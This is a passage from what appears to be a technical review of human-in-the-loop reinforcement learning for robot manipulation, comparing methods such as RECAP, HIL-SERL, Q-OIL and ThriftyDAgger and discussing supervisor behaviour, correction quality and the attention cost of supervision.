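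A short correction does less damage. If the supervisor only lifts the peg clear and hands back control, the policy has to finish the insertion itself, and the buffer records whether it succeeds. Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot alone. They used long takeovers at the beginning, when the policy could do almost nothing useful, and advise stopping these once the policy can make progress on its own.

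The problem becomes more direct when the critic learns from several steps at once. A ten-step target adds up the rewards received over ten steps, then uses the critic's estimate for the rewards after that. If a human takes over within those steps, the human's success counts towards the robot's earlier action. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used ten-step targets to train on stored data from long tasks, because one-step targets spread the final reward too slowly. They switched to one-step targets once the robots were working under supervision, because longer targets had become less effective. They suggest that one reason may be the mixture of human and robot actions.

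*Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two copies of each rescued attempt during an early stage of training. One copy is complete and keeps its final outcome, while the other ends at the takeover and counts as a failure worth zero. The value model can represent both because it predicts a distribution of values rather than a single number. If a state's value is 0.6 according to the complete copy and the two copies count equally, the average prediction is 0.3. The state then looks neither safe nor hopeless, which is reasonable if the robot has so far needed help to get out of it.

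### RECAP: asking the policy for its better actions

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. A VLA with billions of parameters is harder to train this way, partly because many such models generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. Sending the critic's signal back through all those refinements takes a lot of computation and is unstable. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that avoids this problem. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used RECAP to improve its π\*0.6 VLA.

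The robot first attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert also takes over to correct mistakes. The label determines the reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

With no discounting, the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant, so failures get a much lower return.

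A separate network then learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the range of possible returns, rescaled to run from −1 to 0, into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second, so a 200-second attempt at making an espresso takes 10,000 steps. If that is the longest attempt and the bins are evenly spaced, each bin covers about one second of remaining time.

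The advantage of an action compares the predictions one second apart:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. If the network predicts 80 seconds to go and then, one second later, 78 seconds, the robot has gained two seconds' worth of progress in one. Its advantage is $-50-3900+4000=50$ steps. If the second prediction is 81 seconds, the advantage is −100 steps.

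RECAP turns this number into a yes-or-no label. It generally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the steps in the robot's recent attempts count as positive. During training, the VLA receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input and learns to predict the action that followed. It therefore learns from both good and bad actions while distinguishing between them. When the robot is operating, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

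In a hypothetical set of 100 moments when a peg is jammed, the robot pushed 70 times and lifted 30 times. Seven of the pushes and 24 of the lifts received a positive label. A policy trained to imitate all 100 actions would lift 30% of the time, while one conditioned on the positive label would lift 77% of the time, because 24 of the 31 positively labeled actions were lifts.

Human corrections bypass this calculation because RECAP labels every action in a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. For this part of the data, it therefore has the same weakness as imitation. Amin and colleagues say the labeling is reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions, but they also note that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. Suppose the supervisor takes over in 20 further jams and pushes harder each time. All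 20 pushes count as positive, and the share of lifting among the positive examples falls from 77% to 24 out of 51, or 47%.

Rescues can also distort the labels of the robot's own steps, because the value function learns from the outcomes of complete attempts, including rescued ones. If the robot fumbles and an expert repairs the damage within a second, the fumble can get a positive advantage.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. They measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, adding the robot's experience and the corrections more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the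 varied laundry. On box assembly, throughput dropped after the first round of training but had doubled after the second.

The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours straight, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs show that the system can keep working beyond short tests, but the success rates come from separate trials.

Repeated rounds worked less well in a smaller project. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that restocks bags of crisps. They used a public VLA and a single graphics card, and also labelled all corrections as positive. The robot succeeded in 32% of attempts before RECAP, 42% after one round and 22% after two. With only 50 attempts at each stage, the first gain could be due to chance. Sala Sisó and colleagues attribute the later decline to the robot's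 own attempts crowding out the demonstrations in the training data, which narrowed the policy's range of behaviour.

Rewarding task completion also made the robot stop early. Before RECAP, it could restock up to four bags in a row, but afterwards it stopped after one. The designers had defined the task as a single placement, so the value function rated a finished placement more highly than the movements needed to return for the next bag.

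### Updating the robot while it works

RECAP gathers hundreds of attempts and retrains the model before redeploying it. Several systems published in 2026 shorten this cycle by training while the robots are running.

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits the whole process into a session of less than an hour. Its system, TIDE, uses no critic and gives the robot a new policy after every five successful episodes. A person confirms whether each episode succeeded, and only successful ones enter the training data. TIDE then cuts them into sequences of 50 actions and labels each sequence "human" or "robot", discarding any that mix the two. The policy learns from both kinds but always runs with the "human" label.

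In one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the training data contained 41 episodes and 21.6 minutes of movement. The operator was in control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds. TIDE draws human and robot sequences equally often to make better use of those seconds.

TIDE also tested whether updating the policy during the session matters. A comparison system kept the starting policy fixed while people corrected it for the same length of time, then did the same amount of training afterwards. In 20 tests per task, the two tied on one of the four tasks, and TIDE completed one or two more attempts on each of the others. Gu and colleagues describe the final performance as comparable. Updating during the session mainly helped by making improved versions of the policy available sooner.

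Yu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from frequent updates. Their robot first learns with takeovers, then practises on its own with only a success or failure signal at the end of each attempt. On three tasks, including folding laundry, frequent updates led to a final result 32.8 percentage points higher than less frequent updates with equal amounts of new data and training. For box assembly, the frequent schedule had 16 rounds and the infrequent one had 2. The result may differ from TIDE's because the robot practises independently for longer, and each improved policy generates new experience for the next.

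Other systems share what they learn across many robots. *SOP* (2026), by Pan, Feng and colleagues, describes a system from the robot maker AgiBot in which ten two-armed robots send their attempts and takeovers to a central computer. The computer trains one policy for all of them and returns new versions within seconds or tens of seconds. In three-hour experiments using a form of HG-DAgger, the shared policy succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking groceries, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes.

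More robots made learning faster. On the grocery tasks, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 127 minutes and four took 72. After three hours, the success rates were 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%, respectively. Four robots reached 80% sooner than one, but used more total robot time.

In the same system, imitating corrections worked better than RECAP, most clearly on groceries. The robot had to pick the requested product from a large and varied range, and Pan and colleagues suggest that a value function covering so many products is hard to learn. A correction shows directly which item to pick up.

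*Learning while Deploying*, also from AgiBot, emphasises learning from outcomes. Sixteen robots worked for four hours on eight tasks and produced about 60 hours of data. The system stores human takeovers as ordinary experience, with rewards based on the final outcome, and does not label them as good. Its critic estimates the value of the next state from the better actions recorded there, whether by a human or a robot, rather than from their average. This lets a rare successful rescue influence the policy without making it copy every rescue.

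The average score across the eight tasks was 0.95. On the four long tasks, which included brewing tea and mixing a cocktail and took three to five minutes each, the scores were:

| Method | Average score on long tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.77 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, before the robots' online training | 0.79 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, after it | 0.91 |

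Human judges assigned these scores by stage, giving 1 point if the robot completed the stage cleanly, 0.5 if it needed a second try or made a small mistake, and 0 if it failed. The scores are therefore not success rates for whole tasks.

The two AgiBot studies ranked HG-DAgger and RECAP in opposite orders, but they used different tasks and different versions of the methods. Wang and colleagues' version of HG-DAgger trained on successful attempts from the robots' deployment, whereas the original trains only on the human's actions. Corrections may be most useful when the robot cannot determine which object or movement is wanted, while outcome rewards may help more when an early slip causes trouble minutes later.

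### How much of the gain comes from the corrections

The clearest test comes from HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues removed the takeovers and gave the learner 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number:

| Human input | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| The full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

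On the first two tasks, extra demonstrations could not make up for a lack of live corrections. The object-flipping task provides little evidence about corrections, because people could hardly correct such a quick movement.

Much of this happens because the reward comes only at the end of the task. If an untrained robot succeeds by luck once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 15 seconds, its first reward takes about four hours of practice on average. Until then, the critic has no signal to distinguish better actions from worse ones. A human takeover that leads to success provides a reward within minutes, starting from a state that the robot's own behaviour produced.

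A pretrained VLA that already succeeds fairly often needs corrections less. Amin and colleagues trained one to fold T-shirts and shorts better over two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any corrections. Its success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and throughput increased by 50% over the two rounds. The robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections difficult to give. Practice alone can therefore improve a policy substantially, at least when the task is easy and the starting policy is good.

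A second experiment in the same work is harder to interpret as evidence for practice alone, because the paper gives two different accounts of its data. The robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and reached 97% success. Amin and colleagues say in the main text that this required no intervention data, but in an appendix they list 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. For the espresso task, the training data contained 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without, so the doubling of throughput cannot be credited to either kind alone.

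TIDE's results suggest that the two kinds of data work best together. On the bit-insertion task, the full system completed 80% of the stages on average. This fell to 67.5% when it learned only from the human's actions during the session, and to 65% when it also used the robot's actions but without labels showing who had acted. These figures come from one task and 20 attempts per version. The corrections also added to the usable robot data, since some episodes would have failed and been discarded if the human hadn't stepped in.

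Pan and colleagues compared supervised practice using their SOP system with additional demonstrations. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations to a partly pretrained model raised its success rate on groceries from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The experiment used up to four robots, so those three hours may have produced up to 12 hours of robot experience, still far less than 80. The result shows the value of data from the robot's own mistakes, but it does not separate the effect of the human takeovers from that of the practice around them.

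With enough robots, practice might replace many human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots that improve a shared policy without further human demonstrations or takeovers. To measure what corrections add at that scale, researchers would need to run the same fleet for the same number of hours with and without them. The AgiBot experiments instead varied the learning algorithm, the number of robots and the amount of pretraining.

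## When people intervene and how good their corrections are

RLIF assumes that supervisors take over after the robot acts badly, while HG-DAgger and RECAP assume that the supervisor's own actions are good. Researchers often test these methods with simulated supervisors, whose behaviour they must specify in advance. One team found that real people step in at different moments from simulated supervisors and correct the robot less skilfully.

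### Three ways to simulate a supervisor

A simulated supervisor needs a gating function $g$ to determine when to intervene and a human policy $\pi_h$ to supply the corrective actions. The simplest gating function triggers interventions at random, as often as real people intervene, regardless of what the robot is doing. Another kind, used in RLIF's experiments, usually triggers an intervention when the gap between the robot's current action and a better one is large.

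Korkmaz and Bıyık designed a third kind for MILE. They assume that people decide before they see the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_h)=\Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr]-c\Bigr)$$

Here $a_h$ is the action the person would take, $\hat\pi$ is their mental model of the robot, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability, so a result of zero gives 0.5. Economists call this a probit model.

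Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar. Steering around the jar is worth 0, the move the person expects from the robot is worth −3, and the effort $c$ is 2. The chance of a takeover is $\Phi(3-2)\approx0.84$. If the jar is plastic and the expected move is worth only −1, the chance falls to $\Phi(1-2)\approx0.16$. If the person trusts the robot to steer around the jar by itself, the chance is $\Phi(-2)\approx0.02$, even if that trust is misplaced.

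MILE trains the robot's policy and a model of the person's expectations together to predict when the person took over and what they did. It needs no reward because it assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in the log-probabilities of the person choosing them.

MILE reached 80% success at fitting an eight-sided block through a hole with a real robot arm, after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. In a separate study, ten volunteers supervised the same task, with an intervention rate of 30–40%. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained directly on earlier takeovers. However, MILE's model uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may watch for a while before acting, for example to let the robot fail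 in a way it can recover from.

### What eight people did

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied how real people intervene. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a strong reference policy and its value functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, to judge every action.

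They first tested whether people react to single bad actions. At each step, they divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not a person intervened. But progress, the change in $V^*$ over the preceding steps, was lower before takeovers for every participant. People tended to step in after the value had stopped rising or had fallen.

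The study's protocol may have encouraged this pattern. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If this was an instruction, the result partly measures how well participants followed it.

The second finding is that people's actions were worse, on average, when they took over than when they gave demonstrations. With a reward only at the end, a state $n$ steps from success has a value of about $\gamma^n$, so the researchers could convert values into steps. They divided the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for the same kind of action in demonstrations, where 1 would be perfect.

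These averages depend heavily on where people take over. An action that adds two steps has a ratio of 3 when the robot is one step from the goal, but 1.04 when it is 50 steps away. Takeovers also start from awkward positions the robot has got into, where the right move may be harder to find and the reference values may be less accurate. The gap between 3.16 and 1.91 therefore doesn't mean that people became careless when they took over.

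Whole takeovers were also slow. The researchers measured the speed of each takeover as the number of steps closer to the goal it brought the robot, divided by how long it lasted. In 83% of takeovers the robot advanced more slowly than an expert would, and in 30.1% it ended further from the goal than it began. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

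Third, people often solved the task differently from the policy the robot eventually learned. A person might grasp an object from the left while the final policy grasped it from the right. A robot that imitated the corrections could therefore mix two incompatible solutions. At the states where people had intervened, the final policy's actions had values at least as high as those of the people's actions. However, the reference values came from the algorithm that HIL-SERL builds on, so they may favour solutions that such learners tend to find.

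### A simulated supervisor who watches for progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the first finding into a new gate. Let $p$ be the robot's recent progress, meaning the current value $V^*(s_t)$ minus the value $k$ steps earlier. The probability of a takeover is then

$$g=\begin{cases}\alpha & p<\delta\\ \beta & p\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

$\delta$ is a threshold for progress, $\alpha$ is the chance of a takeover when progress is below that threshold, and $\beta$ is the chance when it is not. The settings that best fitted the human data were $k=9$, $\delta=-0.158$, $\alpha=0.60$ and $\beta=0.38$.

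These numbers fit the idea of stalled progress only loosely. Because $\delta$ is negative, a robot that makes no progress stays above the threshold. To cross it, the value has to fall noticeably, for example from 0.60 to 0.44. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, this fall means the robot has gone from about 51 steps away from success to about 82, as might happen if it dropped the object. The fitted supervisor also intervenes fairly often when nothing has gone wrong.

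On held-out human data, the new gate predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. The gate based on single bad actions scored 45% and 11.4%, and random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures. Recent progress is therefore the best of the three predictors of interventions, but most of what triggers them remains unexplained.

A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it identifies the right algorithm. To test this, four people supervised six learning methods on two of the simulated tasks, making 48 runs. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success rate, repeated the ranking with each simulated supervisor, and compared the lists using Spearman's rank correlation:

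$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. Identical lists give 1, and with six methods, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. The progress-based supervisor produced exactly the same order as the real people, so $\rho=1$.

That perfect score comes from comparing two rankings of six methods, two of which were versions of the researchers' own algorithm. Two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn within the allotted steps, so their order at the bottom may be due to chance. The success rates could also differ even though the rankings match.

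The test shows that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. HIL-SERL did better with the random supervisor, while HG-DAgger did better with the one that reacts to single bad actions. Results from simulated supervisors, including most of RLIF's, therefore need to be confirmed with human supervisors.

### A bonus for human steps that does not reward the mistake

If corrections are clumsy but often point in a useful direction, a learner could try them without committing to them. Teegavarapu and colleagues' algorithm, Q-OIL, does this by adding a small bonus $b$ to the reward for every human-controlled step. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, and the task reward then determines whether that was a good idea.

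An ordinary critic would turn this bonus into a reward for making mistakes, the problem Peng and colleagues met when they rewarded human actions directly. Q-OIL avoids the problem by training two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The bonus $b$ is zero when the robot is in control. The policy learns from the second, optimistic critic, but both critics use the first critic's estimate of future value. A bonus can therefore raise the value of a human step but not of the steps that led to it.

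Suppose the robot tilts a peg, and a person then lifts it clear and inserts it. The reward for insertion is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.2. The table assumes that the policy would now make the same two moves after a tilt.

| Step | In control | Value without a bonus | Single critic with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt the peg | Robot | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
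| Lift it clear | Human | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Insert it | Human | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Suppose the robot could instead have kept the peg upright and inserted it on the next step, which is worth 0.90. With a single critic, tilting the peg looks better because it leads to two bonuses, but with two critics, keeping it upright remains the better choice. The task critic can still overrate the tilt if the robot could not have freed the peg by itself, as happens with HIL-SERL.

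The bonus matters less as the robot does more of the work. If the buffer holds one human record and nine robot records of the same movement, the average bonus for that movement is a tenth of $b$. Q-OIL also includes a weak imitation term, which helps early in training.

In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew. When the simulated corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned well and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the least skilled supervisors.

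One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Each evaluation used only 10 to 20 attempts.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to train a small network that adjusts a frozen VLA on a two-armed robot. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL (behaviour cloning plus reinforcement learning), which is the same set-up without the bonus.

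| Task | Full success: BC+RL | Full success: Q-OIL | Intervention rate: BC+RL | Intervention rate: Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The first task had 30 test attempts and the second had 10. On the backpack task, both methods learned to pick up the bottle, but only Q-OIL learned to stretch the pocket and put the bottle in.

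Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants in simulation are a small basis for claims about people in general, and that all their robot tasks were on a tabletop. The bonus also encourages only actions close to those people demonstrated, and it can't convey the idea behind a correction, such as "approach from above".

### Other assumptions about an imperfect supervisor

Other recent methods also treat takeovers as imperfect, but differ in which part of a takeover they trust.

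Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trust people where they are consistent. When people hung a decorative knot on a hook, they picked it up in much the same way each time but varied a great deal when placing it. The method, SiLRI, estimates the average human action $\beta(s)$ and its spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$ in each state, and aims to keep the policy's action $\pi(s)$ within a matching distance:

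$$\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. A separate network raises the weight on imitation where the policy strays too far and lowers it where the policy stays within the limit. Where people vary, the critic therefore has more say.

SiLRI learned to hang the knot every time after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. Averaged over one training run with each operator, SiLRI reached about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger varied more between operators. SiLRI treats consistent corrections as skilled ones, so it handles random errors but fails when someone makes the same mistake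 every time.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, assume only that the person's action was better than the one it replaced. Their method pulls the policy towards the human action $a_p$ and pushes it away from the rejected action $a_w$, by minimising

$$w(s)\,\bigl(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the policy's current action. The weight $w(s)$ is high where the critic still values the human action above the policy's current one, and training pushes it towards zero in states where the robot acts alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward continues alongside, and is essential. Without it, success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%.

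To test this assumption, Mo and colleagues had the supervisor move the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. The success rate for moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI. Rough corrections like these still indicate what to avoid, but they are poor actions to copy.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that good actions lie near human ones, and builds a "fence" around the human actions in each state. Inside the fence, the policy can choose whichever action the critic rates highest, with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, a penalty that grows with distance draws the policy back. A second component estimates each state's value from successful human attempts and keeps the main critic from rating the state below that estimate.

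ReF-HIL succeeded in 92–100% of attempts on five real tasks and first reached 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of training. On a cable-routing task, success after about 70 minutes was 90% without an imitation penalty inside the fence and 45% with one, in one run of each version. However, removing the fence on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95% to 100% and cut the time per attempt by about half. The researchers suggest that the fence restricts improvement when a task needs only small adjustments and people's corrections are inconsistent.

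*ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG, treats only the beginning of a takeover as unreliable. An operator corrects the company's humanoid robot by wearing a virtual-reality headset and making whole-body movements that the robot copies. The operator first has to match the robot's pose, and even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or continue the failing movement. ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and places a penalty of 500 at the end of it, so the critic learns to associate both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling with failure. The recovery that follows has no such penalty.

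The critic is also designed to be optimistic, giving more weight to outcomes better than its estimate than to worse ones. Suppose that half the attempts from a state need 100 more steps and half need 300, with a reward of −1 per step. An ordinary critic would learn a value of −200. An optimistic critic that gave better outcomes nine times as much weight would learn −120, which is closer to the −100 of a good recovery.

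Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the full takeovers, did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations and often moved hesitantly. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, reduced success at erasing the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of three successes in 20 attempts, so it is only weak evidence that the exact placement matters.

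### Why HIL-SERL does worse in other laboratories

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test when its developers ran it, but did much worse as a comparison method in these studies:

| Study | HIL-SERL's success rate |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Trash-bin lid 93%, spoon 47%, T-shaped block 27%, knot 0% |
| Mo and colleagues | Bell 98%, ball 36%, sandbag 16% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | T-shaped block 17%, gear 7%, bottle cap 2%, plug 0%, cables 0% |

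In tests by Zhao and colleagues, HG-DAgger often beat HIL-SERL, reversing the original result. One reason they give is that the robot had more to explore. They moved objects by up to 30 centimetres in each direction and left the arm free to rotate, whereas earlier work, by their account, used a range of under 10 centimetres. A cube 30 centimetres across has 27 times the volume of one 10 centimetres across. In HIL-SERL's memory-card task, the starting position varied by only 4 centimetres in two directions. An imitator such as HG-DAgger can use human guidance immediately, while a reinforcement learner such as HIL-SERL has to discover which actions lead to a reward.

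Tests with a small training budget show which method learns fastest, but not which is best after full training. Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for 32,000 steps on the memory card task and 50,000 on picking up and inserting a USB plug. Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps on their real robot, and 8,000 or 12,000 in the simulated tests with people. HIL-SERL failed to learn within their smaller budget, and they gave the comparison methods extra steps on one real task.

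Some reruns also changed parts of the system. HIL-SERL gave the policy the hand's position relative to where it started, so that the policy would still work when the target moved. Zhao and colleagues gave the policy the absolute position instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted the public code to a different robot and controller. In the peg experiment, changing the controller alone more than halved the number of interventions needed.

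Researchers also know their own method best and may choose tasks that suit it. SiLRI hung the knot every time in its developers' tests, but never succeeded at inserting the plug or routing the cables in the ReF-HIL study. Johannsmeier and Narang also got HIL-SERL's learning method to work reliably on the peg task. HIL-SERL's near-perfect results therefore seem credible for short, precise tasks in a small workspace, but the reruns give good reason to doubt that they extend to larger workspaces and longer tasks without much more training.

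The operator's contribution is harder to establish. HIL-SERL works best with brief, specific corrections, and Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every minor mistake made all the reinforcement learners they tested less efficient. They wrote rules for when to intervene and used the same operator for every method within a task. This makes the comparison fairer, but a style of correction that suits one algorithm may still hold back another. They did not include HIL-SERL when they tested skilled and unskilled operators, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to the operator.

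## The cost of human attention and the effect of sparse feedback

A supervisor who decides when to intervene has to watch the robot throughout training, including when they aren't correcting it. Most studies leave this time out. They report an intervention rate or a single figure, such as Q-OIL's reduction of almost 30% in human effort, but either measure can improve without shortening the supervisor's working day. Limited attention also affects what the policy learns, because a good policy makes few mistakes to correct and a tired supervisor misses some of them.

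### What the intervention rate leaves out

Supervising a robot has at least five costs:

- Watching time is how long the person must keep an eye on the robot, whether or not anything happens.
- Takeover time is how long they control it.
- Interruptions are the occasions on which they have to stop doing something else.
- Switching time is what they need to understand the scene and take control, and later to pick up their other work again.
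- Fatigue is the loss of speed and care that builds up over a session.

The intervention rate measures only takeover time. In the bit-insertion session that Gu and colleagues ran, the operator had to watch the whole session to know when to step in, so this kind of supervision needs about one person per robot. If takeovers were the only demand on the operator's time, the session's intervention rate of 3.69% would allow one person to look after 27 robots.

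Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, included the cost of switching. They define the burden on a supervisor during one attempt as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of times control passes to the human, $L$ is the time lost in switching there and back, and $I$ is the length of a takeover. If a switch costs 20 steps, four takeovers of 5 steps each have a burden of 100, while one takeover of 20 steps has a burden of 40. The intervention rate is the same in both cases. The formula still ignores watching time and fatigue.

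### How far one person's attention stretches

Suppose ten robots each need one minute of help six times an hour. Helping them would take all of one operator's time. In practice ten robots are too many, because several will sometimes get stuck at once. If the times between problems and the lengths of the repairs vary at random, as simple queueing models assume, a stuck robot waits about two minutes on average for its one minute of help, so each robot gets help about five times an hour instead of six. If the operator also needs ten seconds each time to work out what went wrong, eight robots take up 56 minutes of the hour, and the operator has no time for a ninth.

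As a policy improves, the operator corrects it less often, so the learner gets less feedback per hour of watching. If a policy fails once in 1,000 one-minute episodes, the operator makes one correction in about 17 hours. Collecting 100 corrections would take one person almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year. If the policy then failed a tenth as often, the next 100 would take ten times as long.

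### Watching when little happens

Psychologists define vigilance as the ability to monitor a scene for rare but critical events. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace its study to 1943, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes how detection and reaction time typically worsen in the same way during work such as flying drones and long-distance trucking.

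People may miss more events because they become less able to tell them from the background, or because they want stronger evidence before they respond. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, several recent studies attribute much of the decline in detection to this growing caution and to momentary lapses. A more cautious supervisor might still notice a tilted peg but let it go, when an hour earlier they would have intervened, and the learner gets no sign that the standard has changed.

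Monitoring an autopilot is closer to supervising a robot. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people watch a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judge the changes an autopilot made. The waits between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, while their accuracy stayed around 90%.

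This probably understates the problem for robots. Ficarella and colleagues left out the roughly one in ten trials in which people gave no response, and a missed event matters more than a slow reaction. Their longest wait was also a minute and a half, not 17 hours. They could predict slow responses from eye movements beforehand, but with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

After reacting, a person still needs time to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) reviews how long this takes drivers of automated cars. In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, average times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 2.72 seconds is 27 steps. The two-second window that Sirius ignores before each takeover is based on an operator who was already watching.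 Someone called away from other work may need longer, so the window has to suit how the operator works as well as the robot.

If the machine decides when to ask for help, it may not leave the person enough time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars met situations they could not handle and drifted out of their lanes. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did.

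### Robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help lets its supervisor do other things between requests, but it has to detect when it needs help. ThriftyDAgger uses two tests for this.

The novelty test, like HG-DAgger's danger threshold, relies on how much several copies of the policy disagree. Each copy trains on a different sample of the human data. The risk test uses a critic that estimates the discounted chance of reaching the goal, and defines risk as 1 minus that estimate. The risk test can detect states that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of a peg.

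Control passes to the human when either measure exceeds its threshold. The supervisor chooses a budget, say 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The robot gets control back only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the human's. This stricter condition makes takeovers longer but keeps control from switching back and forth. Because each measure has its own threshold, total switches to the human can exceed the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, for a total of almost 2%.

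In that 2021 experiment, a simulated arm threaded a ring onto a peg. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two older systems, request help when they predict that the human would act differently.

| Method | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
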